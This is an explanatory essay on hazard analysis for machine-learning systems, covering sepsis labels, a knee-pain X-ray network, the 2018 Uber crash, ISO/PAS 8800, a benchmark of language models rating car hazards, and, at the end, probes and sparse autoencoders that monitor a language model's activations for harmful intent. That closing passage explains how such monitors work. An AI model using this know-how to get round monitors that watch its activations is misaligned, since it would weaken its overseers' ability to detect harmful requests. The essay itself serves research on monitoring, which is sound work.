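Even the newer definition, Sepsis-3, labels sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would therefore alert them three hours after they wanted to act. Recognising sepsis in a written case is presumably easier than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

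The most serious deviation is again an omission. Under the usual computer version of Sepsis-3, a patient who never gets cultures and antibiotics isn't counted as having sepsis. If the model flags such a patient, the doctor dismisses the alert, and the patient dies of an untreated infection, the alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could include only cases that staff eventually treated, so it can't show whether the model finds sepsis that doctors miss entirely. Retraining on the same outcome would teach the model to give such patients low scores.

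The mistake is in the answers the algorithm learns from, so a more accurate algorithm won't fix it. Physicians could read a sample of full records, including those of patients who deteriorated without receiving antibiotics, and judge who had sepsis and when treatment should have started. Wong and colleagues describe manual review as the standard that automated definitions only approximate. Reviewing all 227,091 encounters would take too long, but reviewing a few hundred would give a hospital some idea of how many cases its chosen outcome leaves out.

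## Knee pain that the experts' grading scale missed

The first version of Epic's alert learned from an outcome that left out some of the patients it was meant to find. Experts' measurements can have similar gaps, and a study of painful knees is a strong argument against letting experts decide which variables a model uses.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some patients with a low grade have severe pain and some with a high grade have little. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade.

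There are two possible explanations for the difference in pain. Black patients may have more damage inside the knee than the grade records, or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, may make the same damage hurt more. Surgery and physiotherapy would help with the first, and psychological or social support with the second. In earlier research, adjusting for the grade barely reduced the difference, which seemed to favour causes outside the knee. This reasoning assumes that the grade captures the damage, but researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

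In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues tested that assumption. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a 2022 philosophy paper, uses their work as its main example of a model designed to remedy an inequality.

### Training on the patient's answer

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people with, or at high risk of, knee osteoarthritis. Pierson and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. They trained a neural network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. A questionnaire gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100, where lower means more pain. Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others.

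The network received only the X-ray and learned to predict the patient's pain score. To compare its predictions with the radiologists' grades, the researchers fitted an equation:

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

Here b is the difference in pain between Black patients and other patients with the same measured knee severity. The more of the pain gap a severity measure explains, the closer b is to zero.

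| Severity measure | Remaining gap in points (95% interval) | Share of the gap explained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 (8.3 to 12.9) | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 (7.4 to 11.9) | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 (3.7 to 8.3) | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The network's prediction explained 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grade did (interval 3.2 to 11.8). It also explained more of the gaps by income (32% versus 16%) and education (30% versus 8%).

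This was possible because the X-rays held information about pain that the scale doesn't record. Each image had about a million pixels, and the grade reduces them to one of five numbers. However carefully the radiologist works, the grade leaves out any sign that isn't part of the scale's definition.

The researchers also had to change the outcome from the radiologists' grade to the patient's pain. As a check on their methods, they trained a similar network to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in grades. That is excellent by the usual standard, but the network had learned to ignore whatever the radiologists ignore. The pain network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, but only that network could show whether the grade missed sources of pain.

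### Who would be offered surgery

Doctors offer knee replacements more often to patients with high grades, although formal guidelines require only some visible damage. Pierson and colleagues therefore treated knees with severe pain and a grade of at least 3 as likely candidates for surgery. They then replaced the grade with the network's prediction, without changing the number of knees classed as severe.

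Among Black patients, the share of knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but didn't qualify fell from 51% to 40%. Black patients in the study had lower odds of knee surgery than others (odds ratio 0.78) and about twice the odds of taking opioids, so a grade that misses their knee damage could be harming them.

The researchers call this analysis speculative. It estimates who might be considered for an operation, but not who would benefit. Replacing a joint relieves pain that comes from the joint. If the network's score partly reflects something else, some of the newly eligible patients would have major surgery for little relief. The model leaves 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, so it can still be useful for comparing groups but is a weak basis for deciding whether to operate on one person.

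### What the network may have learned

Pierson and colleagues couldn't identify what the network relied on, but they ruled out some possibilities. Its predictions weren't just a finer version of the grade. When the researchers sorted the predictions into five levels, the levels matched the grade only 49% of the time and still predicted pain better. The predictions also weren't just a new weighting of signs that radiologists already record, because adjusting for 19 such signs didn't weaken the relation between the predictions and pain.

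A heatmap showed that the network relied mainly on the area around the joint, as a doctor would expect. But *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of masked medical images, found that a model can use the wrong feature within the correct region.

Researchers at Dartmouth Health used the same collection of X-rays to show how serious this problem can be. They trained models that "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The models probably relied on differences between clinics and X-ray machines.

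To check whether their network had memorised the habits of particular clinics, Pierson and colleagues retrained it on four of the initiative's five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average it explained 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Some of the original effect disappeared, but memorisation can't account for most of it.

Race is harder to rule out. Networks can pick up cues in medical images that people can't see, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists race among the attributes that can be unintended predictors. Pierson and colleagues replied that their network still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. This shows that the network learned something besides race, but not that what it learned explains the racial gap.

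Suppose the entire gap came from stress outside the knee. The network picks up a real sign of knee damage that is equally common in all groups, but it also detects race from some irrelevant cue and subtracts an average of 5 points from Black patients' predicted scores. If each predicted point corresponds to 0.9 points of reported pain within each group, the remaining gap is

10.6 − 0.9 × 5 = 6.1

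This is the published figure, although in this invented case knee damage explains none of the gap. The network would also pass the researchers' check, because the real sign predicts pain within each group.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from an experiment the researchers ran to find out whether diverse training data mattered. They retrained the network without any Black patients, and it still accounted for about 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. This network can't have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, though it could have learned cues to something related, such as low income. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The extra effect may come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients, or from a racial shortcut, and the experiment can't distinguish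 between them.

### Telling a cause from an artefact

Comparing the two knees of the same person would be a useful test, because race, income, stress, weight and usually the X-ray machine are the same for both. If the network's score is reliably worse for the knee that hurts more, those factors can't be the reason. The initiative's records already contain a pain score for each knee.

Researchers can also balance suspected confounders between groups and see whether the model still works. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes hip-fracture detection models whose performance collapsed once the confounders were balanced. Another approach is to edit the images. *RoentMod* (2026) adds a specific disease to a real chest X-ray and measures how a model's predictions change. A similar tool for knees could add one candidate sign at a time.

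Passing these tests would make an artefact unlikely. To show that a sign causes pain, researchers would still need to name it, have radiologists find it in new patients without knowing who is in pain, and then test whether treating it relieves the pain.

Inflammation is one possible explanation. In *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* (2024), a radiologist examined the regions of 421 knee MRI scans that a network had associated with pain. Excess fluid or an inflamed joint lining appeared in 30.9% and cartilage loss in 30.6%. Cartilage loss is an unlikely explanation, since an MRI score that Pierson and colleagues had tried included it and explained only 2% of the racial gap. That score didn't include fluid or inflammation. But the 2024 study used MRI, so it doesn't show that a network could detect either on an X-ray.

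Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the pain network on other patients. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict pain from more than 50,000 knee X-rays, but these came from the same initiative. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, covers 33 studies, 32 of which also used that initiative's data for training. Soon after the 2021 study appeared, Health Imaging's *AI sees pain points in x-rays radiologists can’t, particularly in Black patients* reported that the radiologist Judy Gichoya was working on a follow-up at Emory University.

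Emory has since released its own large set of knee X-rays linked to health records. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used an algorithm to sort 20,030 of these patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, where pain was far worse than the X-rays suggested, 54% of patients were Black, compared with 39% of all those sorted. Patients in this group were also less likely to get a knee replacement than those in the group with the most visible damage, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. This confirms in a second population that pain often doesn't match the grade, and that the mismatch is more common among Black patients. It doesn't show whether the extra pain starts inside the knee.

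### A warning sign in the electrocardiogram

Obermeyer later led a study, published in 2026, that came closer to identifying what a network had found. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes it. Cardiologists decide who needs an implanted defibrillator mainly from an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the scan.

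The team trained a network on electrocardiograms, ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The team had more than 440,000 recordings from about 180,000 Swedish patients, linked to death certificates. The network put 2.2% of patients in a high-risk group, and 7% of that group died suddenly each year, compared with 4.6% of patients flagged by the ultrasound test. More than 86% of the high-risk group had not been flagged by the ultrasound test.

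The researchers then built a second network that gradually altered a low-risk patient's recording until the first network rated it as high-risk. Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring of the signal in a single lead was new to the medical literature. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring that could disturb the heart's signals in this way, though Obermeyer calls that link preliminary.

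The network's risk score also worked on separate data from the United States and Taiwan. This is stronger confirmation than the knee study has, because the patients came from other countries and health systems. But the same team did the testing, so another group still needs to repeat it. It would also help to know whether cardiologists can identify the same patients by looking for the slur by eye. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator.

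### Limiting the inputs or guiding the checks

Both studies support Breiman's view that removing variables that have no obvious purpose can lose information. A supporter of hazard analysis can accept this and reply that the analysis can specify the outcome, the tests and the conditions for use while leaving the choice of inputs open.

An analyst might apply the guideword "omission" to the decision to offer knee surgery and consider a patient whose pain comes from joint damage but who doesn't get the operation. One possible cause is that the grade doesn't record the damage. The analyst wouldn't know which sign was missing, but could ask for an outcome that doesn't depend on the grade, such as the patient's own report of pain. This is easier to propose with hindsight. The new outcome also needs scrutiny, because a convenient alternative can be worse. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through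 Machine Learning* cites evidence that using health costs to decide who needs care can put Black patients at a disadvantage.

Pierson and colleagues worked in much this way, although they didn't call it a hazard analysis. They began with two competing explanations and drew up a list of artefacts to check for. They even used the radiologists' list in training, by minimising

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ (signⱼ − predicted signⱼ)²

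The sum covers the 19 signs that radiologists record, including the grade, and λ sets their weight. This pushed the network towards medically meaningful features while still letting it find others.

They also gave the network only the X-ray. Adding income or a history of depression might well have improved its predictions, but nobody could then have used those predictions to judge whether the pain came from the knee.

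So the reason for excluding a variable matters. Epic's developers would have had a good reason to exclude antibiotic orders, because doctors order antibiotics only after they suspect an infection. Being unable to explain why a variable should matter is a much weaker reason, and it would have excluded the slur in the electrocardiogram.

| Situation | The list limits the inputs | The list only guides the checks |
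|---|---|---|
| A real sign that nobody listed | The model can't find it | The model may find it, but someone has to identify and confirm it |
| A misleading variable that someone listed | It stays out, though related variables may carry the same information | It stays in until a test exposes it |
| A misleading cue that nobody listed | It is less likely to get in if the inputs are few and well understood | It may get in and pass every test |

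Models with open inputs can make serious errors if they aren't adequately checked. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, many models for chest X-rays relied on the font of a hospital's labels, on chest drains, or on whether the patient was lying down. Brandon Hill, one of the Dartmouth researchers, says "the burden of proof just goes way up" when people use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

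Limiting inputs is a less practical safeguard for images than for tables. A developer can delete a column of antibiotic orders from a table, but can't easily isolate signs of the clinic in an X-ray to delete them, because they may be spread over the whole image. The Dartmouth team had little success removing such cues because the models learned others instead. For images, protection has to come mostly from testing and restrictions on use.

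Obermeyer suggests a restriction of this kind for the electrocardiogram model. He wouldn't advise anyone to get a defibrillator because of its score, but doctors could use the score to decide who needs further tests. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary scan instead of an unnecessary implant. Doctors could follow a similar rule for the knee network, examining the joint more closely after a high score but not replacing it on the score alone.

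## Automated driving and the 2018 crash in Tempe

The knee grade missed joint damage because its designers hadn't listed every sign of it. The software in a self-driving Uber test car had a similar gap. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019).

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Such software relies partly on machine learning and partly on rules that engineers write. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore describes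 the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

### The last six seconds

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then had to classify her and predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
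| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Still after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

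The software predicted a path from an object's typical goal and its earlier positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane typically had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, and a single position doesn't show movement. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary pace, covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about two lanes. Taken together, Herzberg's positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. But the classification kept changing, and between changes the software assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would stay in its lane.

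Even if the software had classified Herzberg correctly, it might have done so too late. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

### Why the car didn't brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during the delay, but no alert sounded. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

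A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 m/s (43 mph). If it had braked immediately at its limit of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to an extra 5 m/s² each second. With that limit in place, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped little.

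SHARD classes unnecessary braking as a commission and failure to brake as an omission. The way Uber controlled unnecessary braking made a failure to brake more dangerous.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

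The operator was the main remaining control. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The physicians in the simulated intensive care ward stopped most of the dangerous advice, but the researchers had asked them to judge every recommendation. The Uber operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

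### What the Board said about Uber's risk assessment

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, the company's poor oversight of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Nobody had the sole job of assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience managing it.

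The Board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The evidence for this is strong. Uber's trainee operators practised avoiding motorised dummies of jaywalkers on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The people who designed the training knew about this hazard, but the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

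Road testing had not fixed this gap in the software. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The fleet had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. This record probably made the software look safer than it was, because operators could take over whenever it responded wrongly to someone.

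After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake much more abruptly. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other accidents, because Uber had made the changes in response to this crash.

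### When the list is too short

Uber's engineers had chosen the software's categories and goals in advance. Their choices were understandable, since vehicles usually stay in their lanes, but they left out people crossing outside crosswalks, which happens every day. A supporter of black-box methods could argue that a model trained on recorded movements, with no fixed goals, would have learned that people cross anywhere. It might have, if the recordings included enough people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

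However, the engineers' goals described only what road users normally do, while a hazard analysis also covers deviations. An analyst could have applied the guideword "incorrect" to the classification and traced how an error would affect the path prediction. This would probably have revealed the problem of the discarded history without anyone imagining a woman pushing a bicycle. This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, but misclassification is an obvious failure to consider in experimental software.

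### Diagrams drawn by experts, probabilities from data

Several recent methods build the hazard analysis into the statistics. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) recommend that experts draw the arrows of a Bayesian network and that data supply the probabilities. Experts are better placed to identify causes, but their probability estimates are prone to bias. The beta-blocker network, by contrast, learned its arrows from records, so they showed only correlations.

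Their small example uses invented numbers for a camera that sometimes misses objects. The weather affects how brightly the objects are lit, and it also affects the camera directly.

| Weather | Share of the time | Share of objects brightly lit | Bright objects missed | Moderately lit objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 55% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Rain | 30% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Snow | 10% | 10% | 10.5% | 9% |

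In every kind of weather, the camera misses more bright objects than moderately lit ones. But someone who looks only at brightness in the records will see the opposite. The share of bright objects that the camera misses is

(0.6 × 0.55 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.105) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%

The same calculation gives 5.3% for moderately lit objects. Bright light seems to help because most bright objects appear in sunshine, when the camera works well anyway.

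To find out what would happen if someone made every object bright, the engineers have to leave the weather as it is:

P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 5.85%

The word "do" indicates that someone sets the brightness instead of merely observing it. With moderate light, the result is 5.1%.

The camera misses 5.5% of objects overall. Misses rise to 5.66% if engineers follow the correlation and have the software brighten the camera's pictures, but fall to 5.39% if they follow the causal result and shift the pictures towards medium brightness. These differences are small, about 16 more missed objects in 10,000 or 11 fewer.

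The correction works only because the experts included the weather. If they had left it out, the causal calculation would have given 4.8%, the same as the correlation, and they would have chosen the wrong design. Gansch and colleagues suggest that algorithms could later use data to check parts of the diagram.

They also compare their method with fault trees, in which engineers start from a failure and trace it back to combinations of causes. A standard fault tree treats the basic causes as independent, which can be wrong on a road. In a larger invented example, a car has two kinds of sensor so that each can make up for the other's mistakes. Dense traffic weakens both, because it hides objects from one and makes the other less reliable. A miss is about 32 times as likely in dense traffic with heavily hidden objects as in light traffic with nothing hidden.

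Going by the correlation, keeping every object in full view would prevent 60% of misses, but the causal calculation gives 49%. The correlation overstates the benefit because objects are more often in full view in light traffic, which also helps the other sensor.

### A confidence score for automated parking

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use a hazard analysis to estimate how far to trust an object detector while a car is moving. Their example is a self-parking car, and one hazard is a collision with a pedestrian who was hidden from view.

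The researchers trace the hazard to events such as a missed detection, arrange them in a fault tree, and link them to conditions the car can measure, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, with initial probabilities from experts. The network also accounts for the quality of the training data and the detector's uncertainty, which they estimate by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. If the car senses rain, the program recalculates its confidence. This could be useful when a detector gives consistent answers in conditions that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous.

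The method is a proof of concept, and parts of it need more scrutiny. It measures the completeness of the training data by the share of samples that show relevant situations, so a data set could score well even if thousands of its images showed the same rainy afternoon.

The researchers also use simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car can operate safely. One learned rule covers driving faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain under certain lighting conditions, and it classifies the car as within its limits when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside them when visibility is better. Like the asthma rule, this is the reverse of what one would expect. It may reflect a quirk of the simulated drives, and someone should investigate it before a car relies on it.

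### From an acceptable risk to an error rate

A hazard analysis can also help engineers decide how accurate a model needs to be. Pai, a NASA contractor, gives an example from aviation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). As an aircraft taxis, a system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs so that it can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

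The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if detection fails in seven or more. If p is the chance of failure in each image, and failures are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1, this gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted risk. The system reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, so Pai requires the detector to fail in no more than 10% of images.

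A fairly unreliable detector can thus be part of a reliable system, but only if its failures are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images of the same sign in the same fog look much alike, and a trained network that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same input. In the extreme case, where the detector succeeds or fails on all 12 images together, the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Errors can persist, as they did in Uber's software, which had more than five seconds to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and never did.

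### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash was mainly the kind ISO 21448 covers, since the driving software reported no sensor or system failures.

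Engineers at Qualcomm summarise the new specification in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Under the specification, developers should build a safety argument and derive requirements for the AI system from several sources, including safety analysis and weaknesses found in use. They should be able to trace each of these requirements to requirements on the data and back, and should analyse the data set for gaps that could affect safety. They should test the AI system both alone and as part of the larger system. After release, they should monitor it, and they must reapprove any modified version before it returns to use.

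Abbaspour and colleagues apply this to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it could offer the feature where hands-free driving is unsafe. One requirement they derive is that the software calculate, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If confidence falls below 0.80, the software must begin alerting the driver and slowing the car within a tenth of a second.

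The requirements are meant as an illustration, and some of the numbers don't fit together well. For example, the software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one error in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, and the limit of one error makes the 99% requirement redundant. Pai's method of starting from an acceptable risk would help avoid this.

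### How far to trust a hazard analysis

The motorway example also shows that two recognised methods can disagree. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how easily someone can avoid the harm. They then use a table to convert the three ratings into a safety level from A to D (the strictest), or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

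Abbaspour and colleagues rated the wrongly offered hands-off feature as QM, partly because the driver is responsible for using it safely. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and avoidability ratings require engineers to investigate further. A company that used only ISO 26262 might have stopped at the QM rating, relying on the driver as Uber did.

Experts also make mistakes in applying a method. Pai found that the fault tree in an earlier published assessment of the aircraft system had wrongly treated a missing alert as a complete loss of the alert function. An alert can also be missing when all the equipment works, such as when the detector fails to recognise the sign. A team that overlooks this may never ask how accurate the detector must be. Pumfrey's aircraft trial had also exposed a gap in an earlier analysis.

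These cases show that competent analysts miss things, but not how often. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, reports how often engineers agree. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each analysis and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

That is reassuring about the ratings, but the engineers were checking existing analyses of the same malfunction. Two teams starting without an existing analysis might produce much less similar lists of hazards. Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same design and comparing their lists. Even perfect agreement would not prove that a list was complete, because every team could overlook the same hazard.

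### Language models as hazard analysts

Wu and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases from their collection. In each case, a car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The models received details such as the road, weather and speeds, then had to describe the hazard and rate the risk. The researchers tested each model with two kinds of prompt. They also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as giving the highest severity to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

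The scores below are macro-F1. For each category, this measure combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. It then averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Rating | Best language model | Simple rules | Combinations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
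| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Ease of avoiding harm | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Overall safety level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The most dangerous error is to rate a real risk as QM, because the hazard then gets no special safety requirements. The nine models together made this error in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. For cases rated C, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. The written reasoning might reassure a reader even though the ratings had become worse.

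Models also made the opposite error. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was travelling at 40 km/h and already slowing down. The engineers judged the collision easy to avoid and assigned level B, but the model classified it as hard to avoid and assigned level D.

In their written descriptions, the models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but the best score for describing how the hazardous event would unfold was only 0.200. Wu and colleagues say the models often left out details such as bends and slippery surfaces. The test itself may partly explain the low scores. In one printed example, the engineers' description mentions a downhill road, but the printed scenario doesn't say that the road slopes.

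Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded these descriptions. Using one black box to check another is circular unless independent evidence shows that the checker is right. Wu and colleagues looked for such evidence by comparing the grader's scores with those of safety engineers on 180 answers. The scores correlated strongly (0.81 to 0.95, depending on the question). GPT-5.5 agreed with the engineers about as well when it graded answers from two of the models.

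However, the grader could see the engineers' own answer to each case. A company analysing a new car has no such answer, so the result doesn't show that a language model can judge a hazard analysis unaided. The risk ratings don't have this problem, because the researchers compared them directly with the engineers' ratings.

The circularity would be more serious if a company had a language model write the hazard analysis for a learned driving system. A prior analysis is a useful check because it draws on knowledge that the system may lack. If the language model and the driving system both learned mostly from descriptions and recordings of ordinary driving, both could neglect the same rare situation, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

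Wu and colleagues think current models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own. Engineers could write their own list of hazards, then ask a model what they had missed. They could dismiss an irrelevant suggestion in a few minutes, but if the model assessed risk on its own, they might never see a real risk that it had rated as QM.

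## Looking inside language models for dangers named in advance

Wu and colleagues used language models to look for hazards in cars, while other researchers look for hazards in the language models themselves. Some of them examine the numbers a model calculates as it reads and writes.

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Nobody chose or named these numbers, unlike the columns of a pneumonia database, one of which is headed "asthma". The activations may show that a user plans to hurt someone, but that information is usually spread over many numbers.

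Researchers can name a danger first and train a detector for it on a language model's activations, or they can have an algorithm sort the activations into patterns and then try to work out what the patterns mean.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a detector for a concept that someone has chosen beforehand. Researchers collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, run both through the language model, and train a simple classifier on the activations. The usual choice is logistic regression, as in the pneumonia study:

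p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training sets w and the constant b, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

In a simplified example, a model has only two activations. The first is high for violent content and the second for questions, though the researchers don't know this. Training gives them weights of 1 and −2 and adds a constant of −1. A harmful instruction with activations (3, 0) gets a total of 2, which converts to an 88% probability of being harmful. A harmless question with activations (0, 2) gets −5, which converts to less than 1%.

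A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns its own dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations using as few of them as possible. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest version:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns the activations h into feature strengths f, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The second line uses the features to rebuild an approximation of the activations, ĥ. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

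‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second term penalizes every feature in use, so most features are zero for any given text. The researcher sets λ, the size of the penalty.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours using C alone. Researchers then collect the texts on which C is strongest. If nearly all of these texts contain a question mark, the researchers label C "question mark".

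People have to supply these labels, and some features don't fit any label well. Dictionaries can also be too large for a person to check every feature. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has trained some with about 131,000 features.

Researchers can combine the two methods by training a probe on a few autoencoder features instead of on all the activations. This resembles limiting a medical model to a short list of readable variables.

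### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these options. Their team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task. They chose the task of detecting requests for help with something harmful, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

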